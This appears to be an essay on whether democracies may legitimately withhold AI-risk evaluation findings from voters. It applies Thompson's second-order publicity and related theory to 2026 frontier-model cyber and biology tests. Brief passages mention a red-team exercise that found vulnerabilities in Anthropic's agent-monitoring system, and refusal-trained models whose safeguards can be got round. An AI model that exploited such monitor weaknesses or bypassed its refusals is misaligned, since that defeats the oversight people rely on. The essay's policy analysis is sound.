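# Democratic legitimacy when evidence about AI risk is withheld from voters

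## What is withheld about AI risk, from whom and why

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The companies that build them, and government institutes in Britain and the United States, test them for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The findings inform decisions about whether a company releases a model, who gets it first, and what the law requires of developers. Some findings appear in public reports, while others go only to company staff, outside reviewers under contract, or cleared government officials, who may see the material but may not pass it on. Restricted evidence means findings about AI risk that some officials or reviewers may see but the general public may not. The problem for democratic theory is whether a government may rightly act, or decline to act, on grounds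 that its voters cannot inspect.

Democracies have long kept military and intelligence secrets, and well before AI, political theorists had developed accounts of when such secrecy is justified. Much of that work centers on second-order publicity, which is openness about the decision to keep a secret rather than about the secret itself. Newer cases involve AI. In June 2026 US officials asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government unit that tests frontier models before release, to stop issuing public reports, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, in the Hindustan Times, but the unit continued testing.

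### A finding and its layers

A risk finding is a claim, backed by a test or an investigation, that an AI system could cause some harm or that a safeguard would fail to stop it. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is a public and fairly concrete example. In April 2026 the institute, which is part of the British government, tested Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, on a simulated attack against a corporate network that the institute had built. The attack had 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimated that it would take a human 20 hours. The model got ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). It completed the whole attack in three of them, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged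 16.

The risk finding is the institute's inference from those scores that the model can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone has given it access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The model also failed a second simulation, aimed at industrial control systems, though it got stuck on the ordinary IT part. Some of these results were soon out of date. In May, the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of the same model, which finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10.

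A finding like this has several layers, and whoever holds it can disclose or withhold each one separately.

| Layer | What the April 2026 report gives |
|---|---|
| That a test took place | Yes, with the model and developer named |
| Conclusion | Yes, with its limits |
| Size of the effect | Yes: 3 of 10 attempts, 22 of 32 steps on average |
| Method | In outline, with more in a separate paper |
| Raw outputs | Charts of averages and ranges, no transcripts of the attacks |
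| Threshold that triggers action | None given |
| Decision taken | None given, beyond general security advice to organisations |
| Legal basis of any decision | None given |

There may have been nothing to put in the three blanks at the bottom. The AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed, said in an early policy paper that it was not a regulator and was not responsible for companies' release decisions. Thresholds and decisions then rest with the developer or with ministers. But a voter who reads only the test report cannot tell whether a missing layer is being withheld or does not exist, and the two cases call for different complaints.

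Readers also use each layer differently. Knowing that a test took place lets a voter or a journalist ask about it, and knowing the conclusion helps them decide whether to worry. The method lets an outside expert check whether the conclusion follows, and the threshold lets anyone compare the decision with the rule it was supposed to follow. A conclusion published alone can omit a lot that matters. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what a report on a chemical or biological capability test should contain, including the exact model version, how graders scored the answers, human performance on the same test, the result that would have counted as dangerous, and the safeguards active during testing. A developer that tests only the version trained to refuse dangerous requests will get a reassuring score, but that score is little evidence of what the model could do once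 somebody had found a way round the refusals.

In practice, one layer of information can be published while another is withheld. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which measured how far AI models help non-experts with sensitive biology, gives aggregate results but leaves out anything that would work as instructions. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that the US government published its export control thresholds for dual-use technology for decades (bit lengths for encryption, performance figures for hardware) but kept its assessment methods classified. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. Every customer could see that decision, but De Mooy complains that the government had published no criteria for it. CBS News' *White House framework for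 testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that, under the current US arrangement for reviewing models before release, neither the companies nor the administration has to publish even the results or say who took part.

De Mooy holds that classification should protect specific technical findings but never the existence, length or outcome of a review. The export-control precedent partly supports her on thresholds. An encryption key's length is a plain fact about a product, but a capability threshold depends on a test, and a developer who knows the exact threshold might train a model to score just below it.

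### Three routes to restriction

State classification is the most familiar way to withhold evidence. A government body produces or receives a finding, marks it secret, and forbids the officials who see it from sharing it. For example, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has a classified process set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Governments can also withhold findings without formally marking them secret, as the instruction to CAISI seems to show. According to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), Britain's AI Security Institute publishes a selection of its results and withholds proprietary, sensitive and national-security material, but also shares findings with AI companies, national-security partners and foreign counterparts.

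Classification keeps evidence from scientists as well as voters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that relevant data on biological and chemical risk is often classified, especially where it concerns states' own use of AI, and that researchers use harmless stand-in tasks instead, such as synthesising medicines. This leaves the open literature uncertain about the risk. Officials with security clearance may know more than has been published, or may be just as unsure, and outsiders have no good way to find out which.

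In confidential filing, a company gives its evidence to a public authority on the understanding that the authority will not release it. State and EU rules now provide for such filings. There are also voluntary versions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, quotes one developer that aims to tell the appropriate authorities when a model poses a serious unmitigated risk. The developer keeps discretion over what it tells them and does not commit to giving the public its evaluation reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that earlier US agreements, under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave a government standards body access to new models, also made no provision for public transparency about the tests.

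The best argument for filing risk reports with the state is that it brings out evidence that would otherwise stay inside the company. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that developers have good reason to keep quiet about a danger they can't yet fix, because reporting it may bring legal or reputational trouble. They suggested legal protection for those who report. They also favoured sharing general lessons widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies, and some wanted the level of detail to depend on a recipient's security clearance or legal mandate. Such reporting would plausibly get more information to the state, but would not by itself get any to voters.

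A company can redact evidence of AI risk without any official being involved. It may publish its own report with parts missing, or strike passages from an outside reviewer's report. Sometimes the reviewer sees little to begin with. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades disclosure to outside evaluators from minimal to comprehensive, and notes that a company worried about information security may offer only a high-level account of its internal tests. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that when reviewers work inside a developer with employee-like access, the developer should have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The reviewer would keep editorial control and state whether the missing passages matter to the conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues similarly suggest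 that companies writing their own reports leave out the sensitive detail, show it to an independent third party, and publish that party's statement.

Both schemes ask the public to trust a checker in place of the evidence, so both depend on checkers existing. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten published alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim. The evidence is thin, since one person coded only ten papers, and Navaie treats it as a pilot. Still, if independent checking is this rare in published work, nobody should assume that it happens in private.

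### The reasons holders give

The reason given most often for withholding information about AI risk is that it could be misused. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) withholds the details of its high-risk tasks for this reason, and the worry is sound where the details would serve as instructions for causing harm. In biology and chemistry, researchers who run or publish some studies also risk breaching national security laws or the weapons conventions. The misuse argument mostly applies to methods and raw outputs, and is a much weaker reason to withhold a conclusion. The novice-uplift study argues that concealing the conclusion would itself be harmful, because governments and biosecurity specialists could not prepare for a danger they had not heard of.

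A related reason is that some findings reveal what defenders cannot yet detect. Charnock and colleagues recount that in March 2026 a staff member from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Publishing these before Anthropic had repaired them would have shown attackers where the system was weak. Once the repair is in place, most of the case for secrecy disappears. The case for withholding test questions is also temporary. The British institute keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results, and that reason no longer applies once it retires the test.

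Companies also withhold information to protect trade secrets. Reviewers inside a developer will see technical information that would be valuable to competitors, some of it by accident. Charnock and colleagues also record the concern that a review may uncover improprieties and cause legal or reputational damage, though developers have less reason to publicise this concern. It is a reason to withhold only from the company's point of view, because for everyone else finding improprieties is close to the purpose of the review. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Readers can't tell from a redaction whether it covers a dangerous protocol, a training method or an embarrassment.

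Withholding evidence also creates security risks, which are easy to overlook when counting the risks of publishing it. In a June 2026 letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited the unit's public work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which lets businesses avoid them.

### Legitimacy, consent, accountability, contestation

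Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind people, including those who disagree with them. It differs from public acceptance, since a government might be popular because it has hidden its failures. CBS News reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use of AI, but this finding measures confidence and doesn't settle whether the government has the right to rule.

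Consent is voluntary agreement to be subject to a power or to bear a risk. It counts only if the person has some idea of what they are agreeing to and could have refused. In a large democracy, people mostly give it indirectly, through elections and the laws that elected representatives pass.

Accountability means that power-holders must explain their conduct to a forum, such as a legislature, a court or the electorate, that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Briefing a committee that can do nothing afterwards therefore does not make an official accountable to it.

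Contestation means challenging a decision with a real chance of changing it, in court, in a legislature or in public debate. Accountability does not guarantee contestation, because officials can be accountable to a closed committee while the people affected by their decision cannot contest it.

### When the voters bear the risk

Secrets kept from a foreign adversary are comparatively easy to defend. A state hides a submarine's position to keep the adversary from finding it. Voters' ignorance is a side effect that does them little harm, because few of them could use the information and nearly all of them benefit from the secrecy.

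A finding like the one from the April test is about voters' own exposure. The systems it describes as vulnerable are small and weakly defended, and Executive Order 14409 lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that need better cyber defences. The people who run such places can act on what they learn. The British institute followed its result with advice on software updates, access controls and logging that anyone could take up the same day. Voters also have to decide how much risk of this kind to accept in return for useful AI. Test scores cannot settle that question, but voters cannot weigh it without knowing roughly how large the risk is. Whoever withholds the evidence may also be the company that created the risk and profits from the product.

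The difference between nuclear secrets and AI findings is one of degree, since a nuclear arsenal also endangers the people it defends, and hostile states would also be interested in published AI findings. Voters' exposure to AI risk is a reason for disclosure, but it can also be a reason against it, because publication can hurt the people it informs. A hospital might patch its systems after reading a finding, but an attacker who has read the details might target that hospital. For most findings, separating the layers reduces this problem somewhat, since a conclusion and a success rate help the hospital far more than the attacker, while a transcript of the attack mostly helps the attacker. However, McCaslin and colleagues warn of attention hazards, where a report does harm by pointing malicious users towards something they had not thought to try, and a conclusion alone can be enough to do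 that.

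## The test of publicly authorized secrecy

Sorting a finding into layers shows which parts a government could publish, but not who may withhold the rest or how voters could approve of secrecy about things they have never seen. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that a democracy may keep a secret if the secrecy is necessary and the decision to keep it is public.

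### A conflict inside democracy

Thompson places the conflict over state secrecy within democracy, though people often describe it as a trade between democracy and security. Voters need to know what their government is doing to hold it to account, but they also want it to do some things that stop working once everyone knows about them. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) quotes Thompson as writing that, for such policies, "the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process". Chinen's example is the American code-breakers who were reading Japanese diplomatic messages before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Publishing the messages would have helped the country judge the danger, but Japan would then have changed its codes.

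A government that published everything would also let its voters down. Thompson concludes that the case for some secrets draws on the same values as the case for openness. In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, Mokrosinska (2018) finds it unclear which values he means. In *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy*, she looks for a firmer basis for secrecy in the nature of political authority.

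On Mokrosinska's reading, Thompson sets two conditions. The secrecy must be necessary, meaning the policy would fail without it, and there must be "second order publicity about first order secrecy". First-order secrecy keeps a fact, process or policy from the public. Second-order publicity requires people to know that something is being kept from them, who decided this, why, and within what limits.

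Necessity alone is a weak condition, because the people who want the secret are usually the ones who call it necessary. A writer on the Blog of the APA (2026) likewise questions whether a severe enough threat makes secrecy legitimate. Thompson remarks that citizens might well consent to such policies if given the opportunity, but any government can say that about any policy. Second-order publicity gives citizens that opportunity. They still cannot see the secret, but they can object to keeping it, vote against the people who keep it, or change the law that allows it.

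A government can partly soften the dilemma in two ways: by disclosing a secret later, when it has lost its value, or by describing a policy in general terms without the details. Thompson and Amy Gutmann had already combined the two in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), in a passage that Sagar (2007) quotes in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*. They let a government keep the details of a policy secret, but not the policy itself. Citizens must know that the details are secret, have a chance to decide beforehand whether the policy is justified, and be able to review the details after the government has carried out the policy. Sagar illustrates this with secret prisons. A government could withhold anything about a particular prison, but its citizens would first have to approve of having secret prisons.

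Later disclosure often comes too late to prevent anything, and officials who control the timing can put it off until everyone responsible has left office. Disclosure in general terms can be so vague that nobody could disagree with it, as when a ministry announces that it takes steps to protect the public from dangerous AI models. Thompson wants a public decision on how late and how general the disclosure will be.

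### Kant, Bentham and Luban on publicity

Immanuel Kant proposed a publicity test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Actions that affect the rights of other people are wrong, he wrote, "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. *Publicity* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the test as hypothetical and negative. Officials ask what would happen if they announced their principle, but they need not announce it. A principle that could not survive being announced is wrong, but passing the test does not prove that a principle is right. Because the test covers only the principle, a particular action can remain secret.

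Whether secrecy passes the test then depends a lot on how officials word the principle. The encyclopedia's example is a police raid on the mafia. A principle that included the date of the raid would fail Kant's test, because announcing it would send every mafioso into hiding, even though the raid is not unjust. Worded as "the police may carry out surprise raids on organised crime", the principle passes. But the wording can also be too broad. A sufficiently powerful government could announce without any trouble that "the state may hide whatever it thinks best", and the encyclopedia notes that, on Kant's own reasoning, the stronger a despot is, the more easily he can pass the test. A usable test of secrecy therefore has to specify how detailed the principle must be, so that it rules out some secrecy without making officials reveal details such as the date of a raid.

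The philosopher David Luban wants policies to actually be made public more often, because he thinks the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that they will face it. He also distinguishes several meanings of "public": everyone knows or could know a fact, everyone also knows that the others know it, or people are actively debating it. According to the encyclopedia, Kant probably did not mean active debate, since he was imagining an ideal and rational public. Active debate is closer to what Thompson needs, because a real electorate has to be able to say no.

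Jeremy Bentham also wanted actual publicity. He made it the rule for a legislature's proceedings and listed exceptions, including publicity that would help an enemy. According to Sagar, the modern effort to limit state secrecy to information that governments withhold for legitimate security reasons began with Bentham. Gutmann and Thompson tied publicity to the duty to justify decisions. In Chinen's account of their later work, people who impose a decision on others owe them reasons they can understand.

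The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held nearly the opposite view to Thompson. He thought secrecy could make an otherwise wrong action right, because most people would misapply the principle behind it if they knew of it. He added that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. Luban calls this position "conspiratorial utilitarianism". An official who conceals a whole testing programme because the public would panic reasons much as Sidgwick did. The official may be right about the panic, but nobody outside can check that prediction or vote on it.

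### Deep and shallow secrets

Second-order publicity requires at least that people know there is a secret. Gutmann and Thompson call a secret deep when its "very existence" is hidden from citizens, and shallow when citizens know that something is secret but not what it is. The legal scholar David Pozen, whose 2010 work Mokrosinska cites, treats the two as ends of a scale. A secret's depth depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they find out.

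The scale is useful because the same secret can have different depths for different people. Anyone who read the press reports of June 2026 knows that CAISI kept testing AI models after officials asked it to stop publishing, so its results are a shallow secret to them. If CAISI finds something alarming and tells only a few cleared officials, the finding is a deep secret to everyone else, including most of the legislature. The public would know that tests happen but would not suspect that one had gone badly.

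Mokrosinska argues that deep secrets, whose existence citizens don't suspect, lack authority. When a state marks a file "classified", it tells citizens not to seek or disclose the contents, and they can follow that instruction. If they don't know the file exists, the state has given them no instruction, so it cannot claim that they owe it obedience. That seems right, but the people keeping a deep secret hardly need obedience, because citizens won't knowingly seek or disclose a file they don't know about. The more practical complaint is that nobody can question, challenge or set a time limit on a secret they don't suspect.

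Some secrets still seem to need to be deep. An intelligence agency may give a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists, because either answer would help an adversary. Here too, a legislature can openly debate the conditions under which agencies may do this, which would make the practice shallow even though each secret is deep or nearly so.

### The checklist

Thompson's demand is easier to apply as a set of questions about a particular secret. Some of the answers come from Thompson or his work with Gutmann. Others are additions that let an outsider tell whether the holder of the secret has complied.

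| Question | Thompson, or Gutmann and Thompson | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Do voters know that the secret exists? | Yes, this is the core of second-order publicity | For AI findings, a running count of withheld reports |
| Who authorized it? | Citizens should be able to decide on the policy in advance | A named office and a published legal power |
| Is the reason public? | Secrecy must be necessary, and citizens must be able to challenge it | A separate reason for each withheld layer |
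| Is the scope stated? | Details may be secret, the policy may not | A list of the withheld layers and of the people who may see them |
| Does it end? | Citizens review the details afterwards | A date, or an event that ends the secrecy |
| Who reviews it? | Citizens, after the fact | Someone independent who can see the material now |

The additions about scope and review draw on Mokrosinska. She holds that citizens may set both the policy areas in which a government can classify information and the conditions for doing so. She also holds that a committee with access can respond in time when later disclosure would come too late. In her examples of how secrecy ends, Dutch law requires declassification of old files at 25, 50 and 75 years, whereas Poland reviews its classified documents every five years. Neither schedule suits AI very well, because a developer may replace a model within months.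 It is often better to end secrecy once the developer has repaired the fault or the institute has retired the test than on a fixed date.

A government could publish a good rule for withholding dangerous findings and never disclose whether it had used the rule twice or two hundred times. Publishing a yearly count of withheld reports would let voters see whether the exception has become the norm, while revealing almost nothing about any one finding.

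The first question is close to an absolute requirement, because voters who don't know that a secret exists can't ask the other five. Failures on the others are matters of degree. For example, a secret with a named authorizer and a vague end date is much more legitimate than one with neither. Like Kant's test, the checklist is negative, so a government can pass every question and still have made a bad decision about the risk.

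Chinen thinks democratic principles rightly frame questions about secrecy but give only rough guidance on the answers, partly because secrecy sometimes protects the flow of information that informed consent depends on. A checklist built on those principles will likewise be more useful for identifying flagrant cases than for deciding close ones.

### A pathogen finding, layer by layer

In a hypothetical case, a government institute gives 60 volunteers with no training in biology a planning exercise involving a dangerous pathogen. Half use a new AI model and the other half use only the internet. Most of the model's users get past a step where nearly everyone in the other group gives up. The institute concludes that the model gives material help with the pathogen. Ministers allow the company to sell the model anyway, on condition that it adds a filter to block such questions.

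The transcripts, the name of the pathogen and the step at which the model helped should all stay secret. An attacker could use them directly, and voters don't need them to judge what the ministers did. This secrecy has no natural end, because a dangerous laboratory procedure does not become safe when the next model comes out. The public can ask for little more than a review every few years by someone able to tell whether the details have since become common knowledge.

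The institute can outline its method by stating how many volunteers took part, what the comparison group had, and whether the tested version of the model still had its trained refusals. It can withhold the exact test questions until it stops using them.

How precisely to report the size of the effect is harder to decide. An exact figure would help outside experts, but it might also attract people who want that kind of help from the model. As a compromise, the institute could rate the effect "material" on a published scale that defines the word as help at a step where untrained people otherwise fail. This would tell voters less than an exact figure, but more than the ministers' assurance that the risk was manageable.

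The conclusion has to be published, but the timing depends on whether people can already use the model. Disclosing that an unreleased model gave novices material help gives attackers nothing they can use. Once the model is released, naming it would identify it for attackers, so the institute has a fair case for withholding the name until the filter works. It has a much weaker case for withholding the fact that some model reached this level, since hospitals and public-health agencies can prepare without knowing which model it was.

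The threshold, the decision and the legal basis should be public in every version of the case. A definition in words, such as "material help to an untrained person", is enough for the threshold. The exact passing score can stay secret so that developers cannot train towards it, but the definition and the consequence of crossing the threshold can be published because they contain no biology.

Suppose the ministers hide the threshold and announce only that they reviewed the model and allowed its release. Nobody outside the government can then tell whether they followed a rule. They may have stopped a smaller company's model last spring over a weaker result, or changed the threshold after seeing the score. Voters who think the country should never accept material help with a pathogen, with or without a filter, can't object, because they don't know the government has accepted it. Voters should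 have decided how much risk to tolerate, but officials have decided for them while appearing to apply a technical standard.

Hiding the decision does a different kind of damage. People notice when a government blocks a model, because the product is missing and the company may complain, but they see nothing when it lets a model through after a bad result. The permissive decision is therefore easier to keep as a deep secret, one the public doesn't know exists, and it is also the decision that exposes the public to the risk. If the filter later fails, the public won't know that ministers had relied on it.

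With both hidden, little is left of second-order publicity. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, called this a layering of secrecy, in which both the decisions and the orders behind them are opaque. The witness accepted that secret orders may sometimes be justified but wanted governments to be open about where and when they use secrecy. In the invented case, that openness would do very little harm, because it would not help anyone grow anything dangerous. Ministers could publish the definition of the threshold, the fact that a model had crossed it, the condition they imposed, the law they acted under, and the date of the next review.

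### Judging a reason without seeing the secret

The checklist's weakest requirement is a public reason for secrecy. To judge whether a reason is good, a voter has to estimate the harm that disclosure would do, which depends on what the secret contains. Sagar argues against Gutmann and Thompson that nobody can estimate this harm in public without giving away the secret, so democracies leave the estimate to the executive, the body they were trying to check. He likens this to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. Stating the reason can itself be harmful, and the executive estimates that harm too. Voters who insist on hearing reasons may get only very general ones.

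Sagar's evidence is the budget of the American intelligence agencies. For half a century officials refused to release even the total, saying that disclosure would endanger sources and methods. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, told Congress that with a single figure "you will immediately get a debate as to what it includes", and that descriptions of the agencies' activities would soon follow. In a 2005 case a judge held that it did not matter whether the person requesting the figure thought it harmless, because the law left that judgment to the director of central intelligence. On paper the secrecy had a public reason, a named authority and a legal basis, but voters learned nothing that would help them judge whether it was necessary.

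Events after the case weaken the objection a little. In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring the government to publish the total, and officials have published it annually since. Congress did not need the details of any operation to decide that a single sum was too general to deserve protection.

This suggests, in answer to Sagar, that voters can judge kinds of secret in advance without judging each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Glomar responses in a similar way. A rule that lets an authority withhold even its reasons, where the reasons would reveal what it may legitimately hide, can survive publicity as long as people have openly discussed the legitimate grounds for secrecy and there are procedural checks. Voters can easily decide, without reading a laboratory protocol, that the government should keep working protocols for dangerous pathogens secret. A category such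 as "sensitive findings about AI" is harder to judge because it could cover the protocol, the threshold and information that would merely embarrass a minister. Advance approval is meaningful only when the category is narrow enough for voters to imagine what falls outside it.

Deciding the rules for disclosure in advance also guards against selective disclosure. In 2016 the FBI published records of its investigation of Hillary Clinton "in the interest of transparency", and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why it would not do the same for its inquiries into the 2008 financial crisis. Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, observes that the FBI director's appeal to transparency could not explain the difference, and that people tend to want more openness from politicians they dislike than from those they favour. An agency that published bad results for one AI company and withheld a rival's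 would face the same question, which a rule adopted beforehand might help it answer.

Advance approval leaves a gap, because somebody still has to decide whether a particular finding belongs to the approved category. An official could file an awkward report under "pathogen protocols" without voters knowing. A reviewer from outside the holder's chain of command can narrow the gap by reading the file and stating publicly whether its contents match the label. This is far easier to judge than whether disclosure would do more harm than good, and the answer reveals nothing new. Mokrosinska acknowledges a weakness in such review, which is that reviewers depend on the holders of secrets to hand over the material. A reviewer can't check a file that nobody has mentioned, so the reviewer also needs to receive the running count.

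A later audit can test the predictions used to justify secrecy. If officials said that a disclosure would let attackers bypass a safeguard, an auditor can check two years later whether the safeguard had been repaired and, if so, why the report was still secret. The prospect of such an audit may also make officials more careful when they first decide. But an audit cannot undo a decision. Chinen recounts how the US government based its case for invading Iraq in 2003 partly on classified evidence of weapons programmes and links to terrorists. The invasion cut the debate short, and both claims turned out to be false. Releasing a model can be similarly hard to reverse, particularly when the developer lets anyone download it. Audits therefore work better for decisions that officials can revisit, such as a condition on a model that runs only on the company's own servers.

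Outsiders can also test the argument for secrecy without access to the secret. Chinen suggests asking whether adversaries already know about the method the secrecy protects, whether they could easily counter it if they learned of it, and how much the secret information mattered to the decision. He recommends heavily discounting the case for secrecy when its proponents cannot answer well. He also compares that case to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid an action whose harm they cannot rule out. Officials can nearly always say that disclosure might cause some harm, so that possibility alone is a poor guide to what they should withhold.

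These questions should work better for AI than for espionage, because independent researchers can often run comparable tests on any model on sale, whereas nobody outside an intelligence agency can re-create an intercepted message. Some researchers have published aggregate results on how much models help novices with biology. If they find that models help much less than a ministry has implied, voters have a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on leaked documents. But outside groups may lack the money or legal protection to run the most dangerous tests, and they usually work with models that still have their safeguards on. They cannot test unreleased models, so Sagar's objection applies almost fully to those.

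The test also applies to unforeseen dangers. Voters can approve categories of secrecy in advance only for dangers that someone has thought of, and AI systems may turn out to have dangerous abilities that fit none of those categories. An official who learned of such an ability would be tempted to stretch an existing category to cover it. A better rule would let the official withhold the finding for a short fixed period. The government would have to announce at once that it had used this power, and the secrecy would lapse unless the legislature created a new category to cover the finding. The legislature would have to debate the category in general terms, and most members would not know what had prompted it. That is an uncomfortable way to make law, but members would at least know that they were legislating without this information.

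## Whether voters can consent to evidence they cannot see

When a legislature approves a category of secrets, it agrees on voters' behalf to withhold information that neither it nor they have seen. Whether this amounts to consent depends on how much people must know before they can agree to something. Some defenders of secrecy think it is enough that voters would agree if they knew the facts. Mokrosinska thinks voters need to know only who decides and under what rules. Officials under pressure tend to avoid the question and say that the danger leaves them no choice.

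### Hypothetical consent

The argument from hypothetical consent starts from something voters want, such as protection from a dangerous technology, that the government can provide only if it keeps certain evidence secret. Voters who understood this would agree to the secrecy, the argument goes, so the government may treat them as if they had agreed. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* suggests that Thompson relies on this idea without naming it when he says that citizens might well consent to secret policies if they had the chance.

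The same reasoning allows a surgeon to operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency, because nearly everyone in that condition wants to live and the patient cannot answer. But voters can at least say which kinds of secret they would accept, so guessing their answer is a poor substitute for asking them.

In the 1970s the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In his example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he didn't know its value. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. His willingness to sell on Monday wouldn't make it fair to force him to sell at that price on Wednesday. A defender of secrecy can reply that what matters is what fully informed voters would accept, and the owner on Monday was not fully informed. That improves the argument, but a buyer still may not take the painting and leave the money, even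 if the owner would gladly have sold it at full price. If informed people would accept a policy, that is evidence that the policy is reasonable, but it doesn't show that anyone gave permission for it.

The prediction is also doubtful, because the officials who make it usually want to keep the evidence secret. They have to predict the response of millions of people who disagree with one another, and a forecast that most would say yes gives no reason why the rest should be bound. People who are actually asked can also attach conditions, which a yes-or-no forecast leaves out. In the invented pathogen case, voters might have agreed to the sale only if the company waited six months or paid for hospitals to prepare.

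Hypothetical consent is most useful for details within a category of information that voters have actually agreed to keep secret. If they have agreed that the government may hide working protocols for dangerous pathogens, an official can reasonably assume they would want a particular protocol hidden.

### Authorizing a power without knowing its uses

Mokrosinska's own account begins with the idea that the duty to obey an authority's rule comes from who made the rule and how they made it, whatever its merits. Hobbes described commands in roughly this way, and the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart later called the feature content-independence. A friend who tells you to take the earlier train has to convince you that it is better, but a tax deadline binds people who would have preferred another date, because the legislature had the right to set it.

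Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, bases a defence of secrecy on the idea that people in a modern society disagree about what justice requires but need common rules anyway, so a democratic decision has to bind those who think it mistaken. Citizens who authorize such decisions approve a procedure and a set of limits, and need not judge each result. She reasons that they therefore need not know each result either. If they can authorize a policy they simply haven't heard about, they can also authorize one the state is hiding from them.

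Under Mokrosinska's argument, a policy loses its authority if it violates justice or equality, or if officials adopt it outside the areas and conditions that citizens have set for classification. Citizens must also be able to hold officials to account, so the argument covers only shallow secrets. Thompson thinks that openness about secrecy partly makes up for what citizens don't know, so that they can authorize the policy. Mokrosinska thinks their ignorance doesn't damage the policy's authority, but she still values the openness because it helps accountability.

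The argument is weakest where it moves from what a citizen judges to what she knows. A taxpayer who finds the deadline foolish has to meet it, but she can also campaign to change it, which is part of why being outvoted is tolerable. When the evidence is secret, she still has the duty but loses most of the means to campaign. Content-independence implies that her duty doesn't depend on her agreement, but not that she had no claim to the information. Some philosophers, including George Klosko, have criticised the idea of content-independence itself, so the argument could also fail at its first step.

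Citizens also need to know something about a secret policy's content to check whether it stays within the limits. On Mokrosinska's account, a policy that treats some people unequally has no authority, but the public can't detect the unequal treatment if the policy is hidden. She answers that a committee with access to the material can check on the public's behalf. The government's right to secrecy then depends on the committee doing its job, so her argument gives very little support for secrecy where officials mislead the committee or its members never ask questions.

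She considers another objection, from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, that "what cannot communicate with people cannot have authority over them". On this view, a hidden rule has no authority because it can't guide anyone. She replies that many secret rules guide only officials, who do know them. An instruction to intelligence officers can still guide them even if the public can't read it. Applied to AI, this reply would rule out a capability threshold that the government conceals from the developers who must comply with it, but it would allow one that only the developers and a few officials know. The reply addresses only who must know a rule in order to follow it, and leaves out the people who bear the consequences. A rural hospital exposed to the model's abilities would therefore have no complaint, since the rule never told the hospital to do anything.

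Authority over conduct is also different from authority over belief. A government can require a company to delay a model even if the company disagrees, but it can't in the same way require voters to believe that the model was dangerous or that the version now on sale is safe. When a minister says that secret tests were reassuring, the minister is offering testimony, and its value depends on the minister's reliability and the evidence behind it. Voters need beliefs about the danger to choose between parties with different AI policies, and a valid procedure for classifying evidence can't give them those beliefs.

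Mokrosinska's account also implies that an AI developer has no democratic authorization to withhold its own test results unless a legislature has passed a law that protects them. She denies that a democratic state has any right to privacy against its citizens, because private matters are nobody else's business, and what the state does is its citizens' business. Similarly, a stockbroker may use her own judgment about a client's money but can't call her trades private after losing it. A right to secrecy comes from the people the secret is kept from, as when someone asks a friend to keep the plans for a surprise party from her. Voters can give their government such a right, but a developer can't claim the government's authorization as its own. It may have property rights or contracts to rely on.

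### Why necessity does not confer authority

Governments more often defend a secret by saying that it is necessary. Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, argues that necessity doesn't make a secret legitimate. In her view, a necessary secret can be legitimate, but something else has to make it so. She restated the argument in March 2026 on the Blog of the APA.

She finds two versions of the appeal to necessity. One concerns the survival of the state. Poland refused to confirm or deny that the CIA had run secret prisons on its territory, and its leaders defended the secrecy as part of an alliance that protected the country from Russia. The other concerns the government's ability to act. Britain refused to release the minutes of the March 2003 Cabinet meetings about war in Iraq, saying that ministers needed to challenge one another in private. Both versions can expand to cover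 many areas of policy. Governments have come to treat migration, energy, public health and finance as security matters, and Britain's Security Service Act of 1989 gave the service the task of safeguarding the nation's economic well-being. AI, which has uses in nearly every industry, would easily fit such a broad definition of security.

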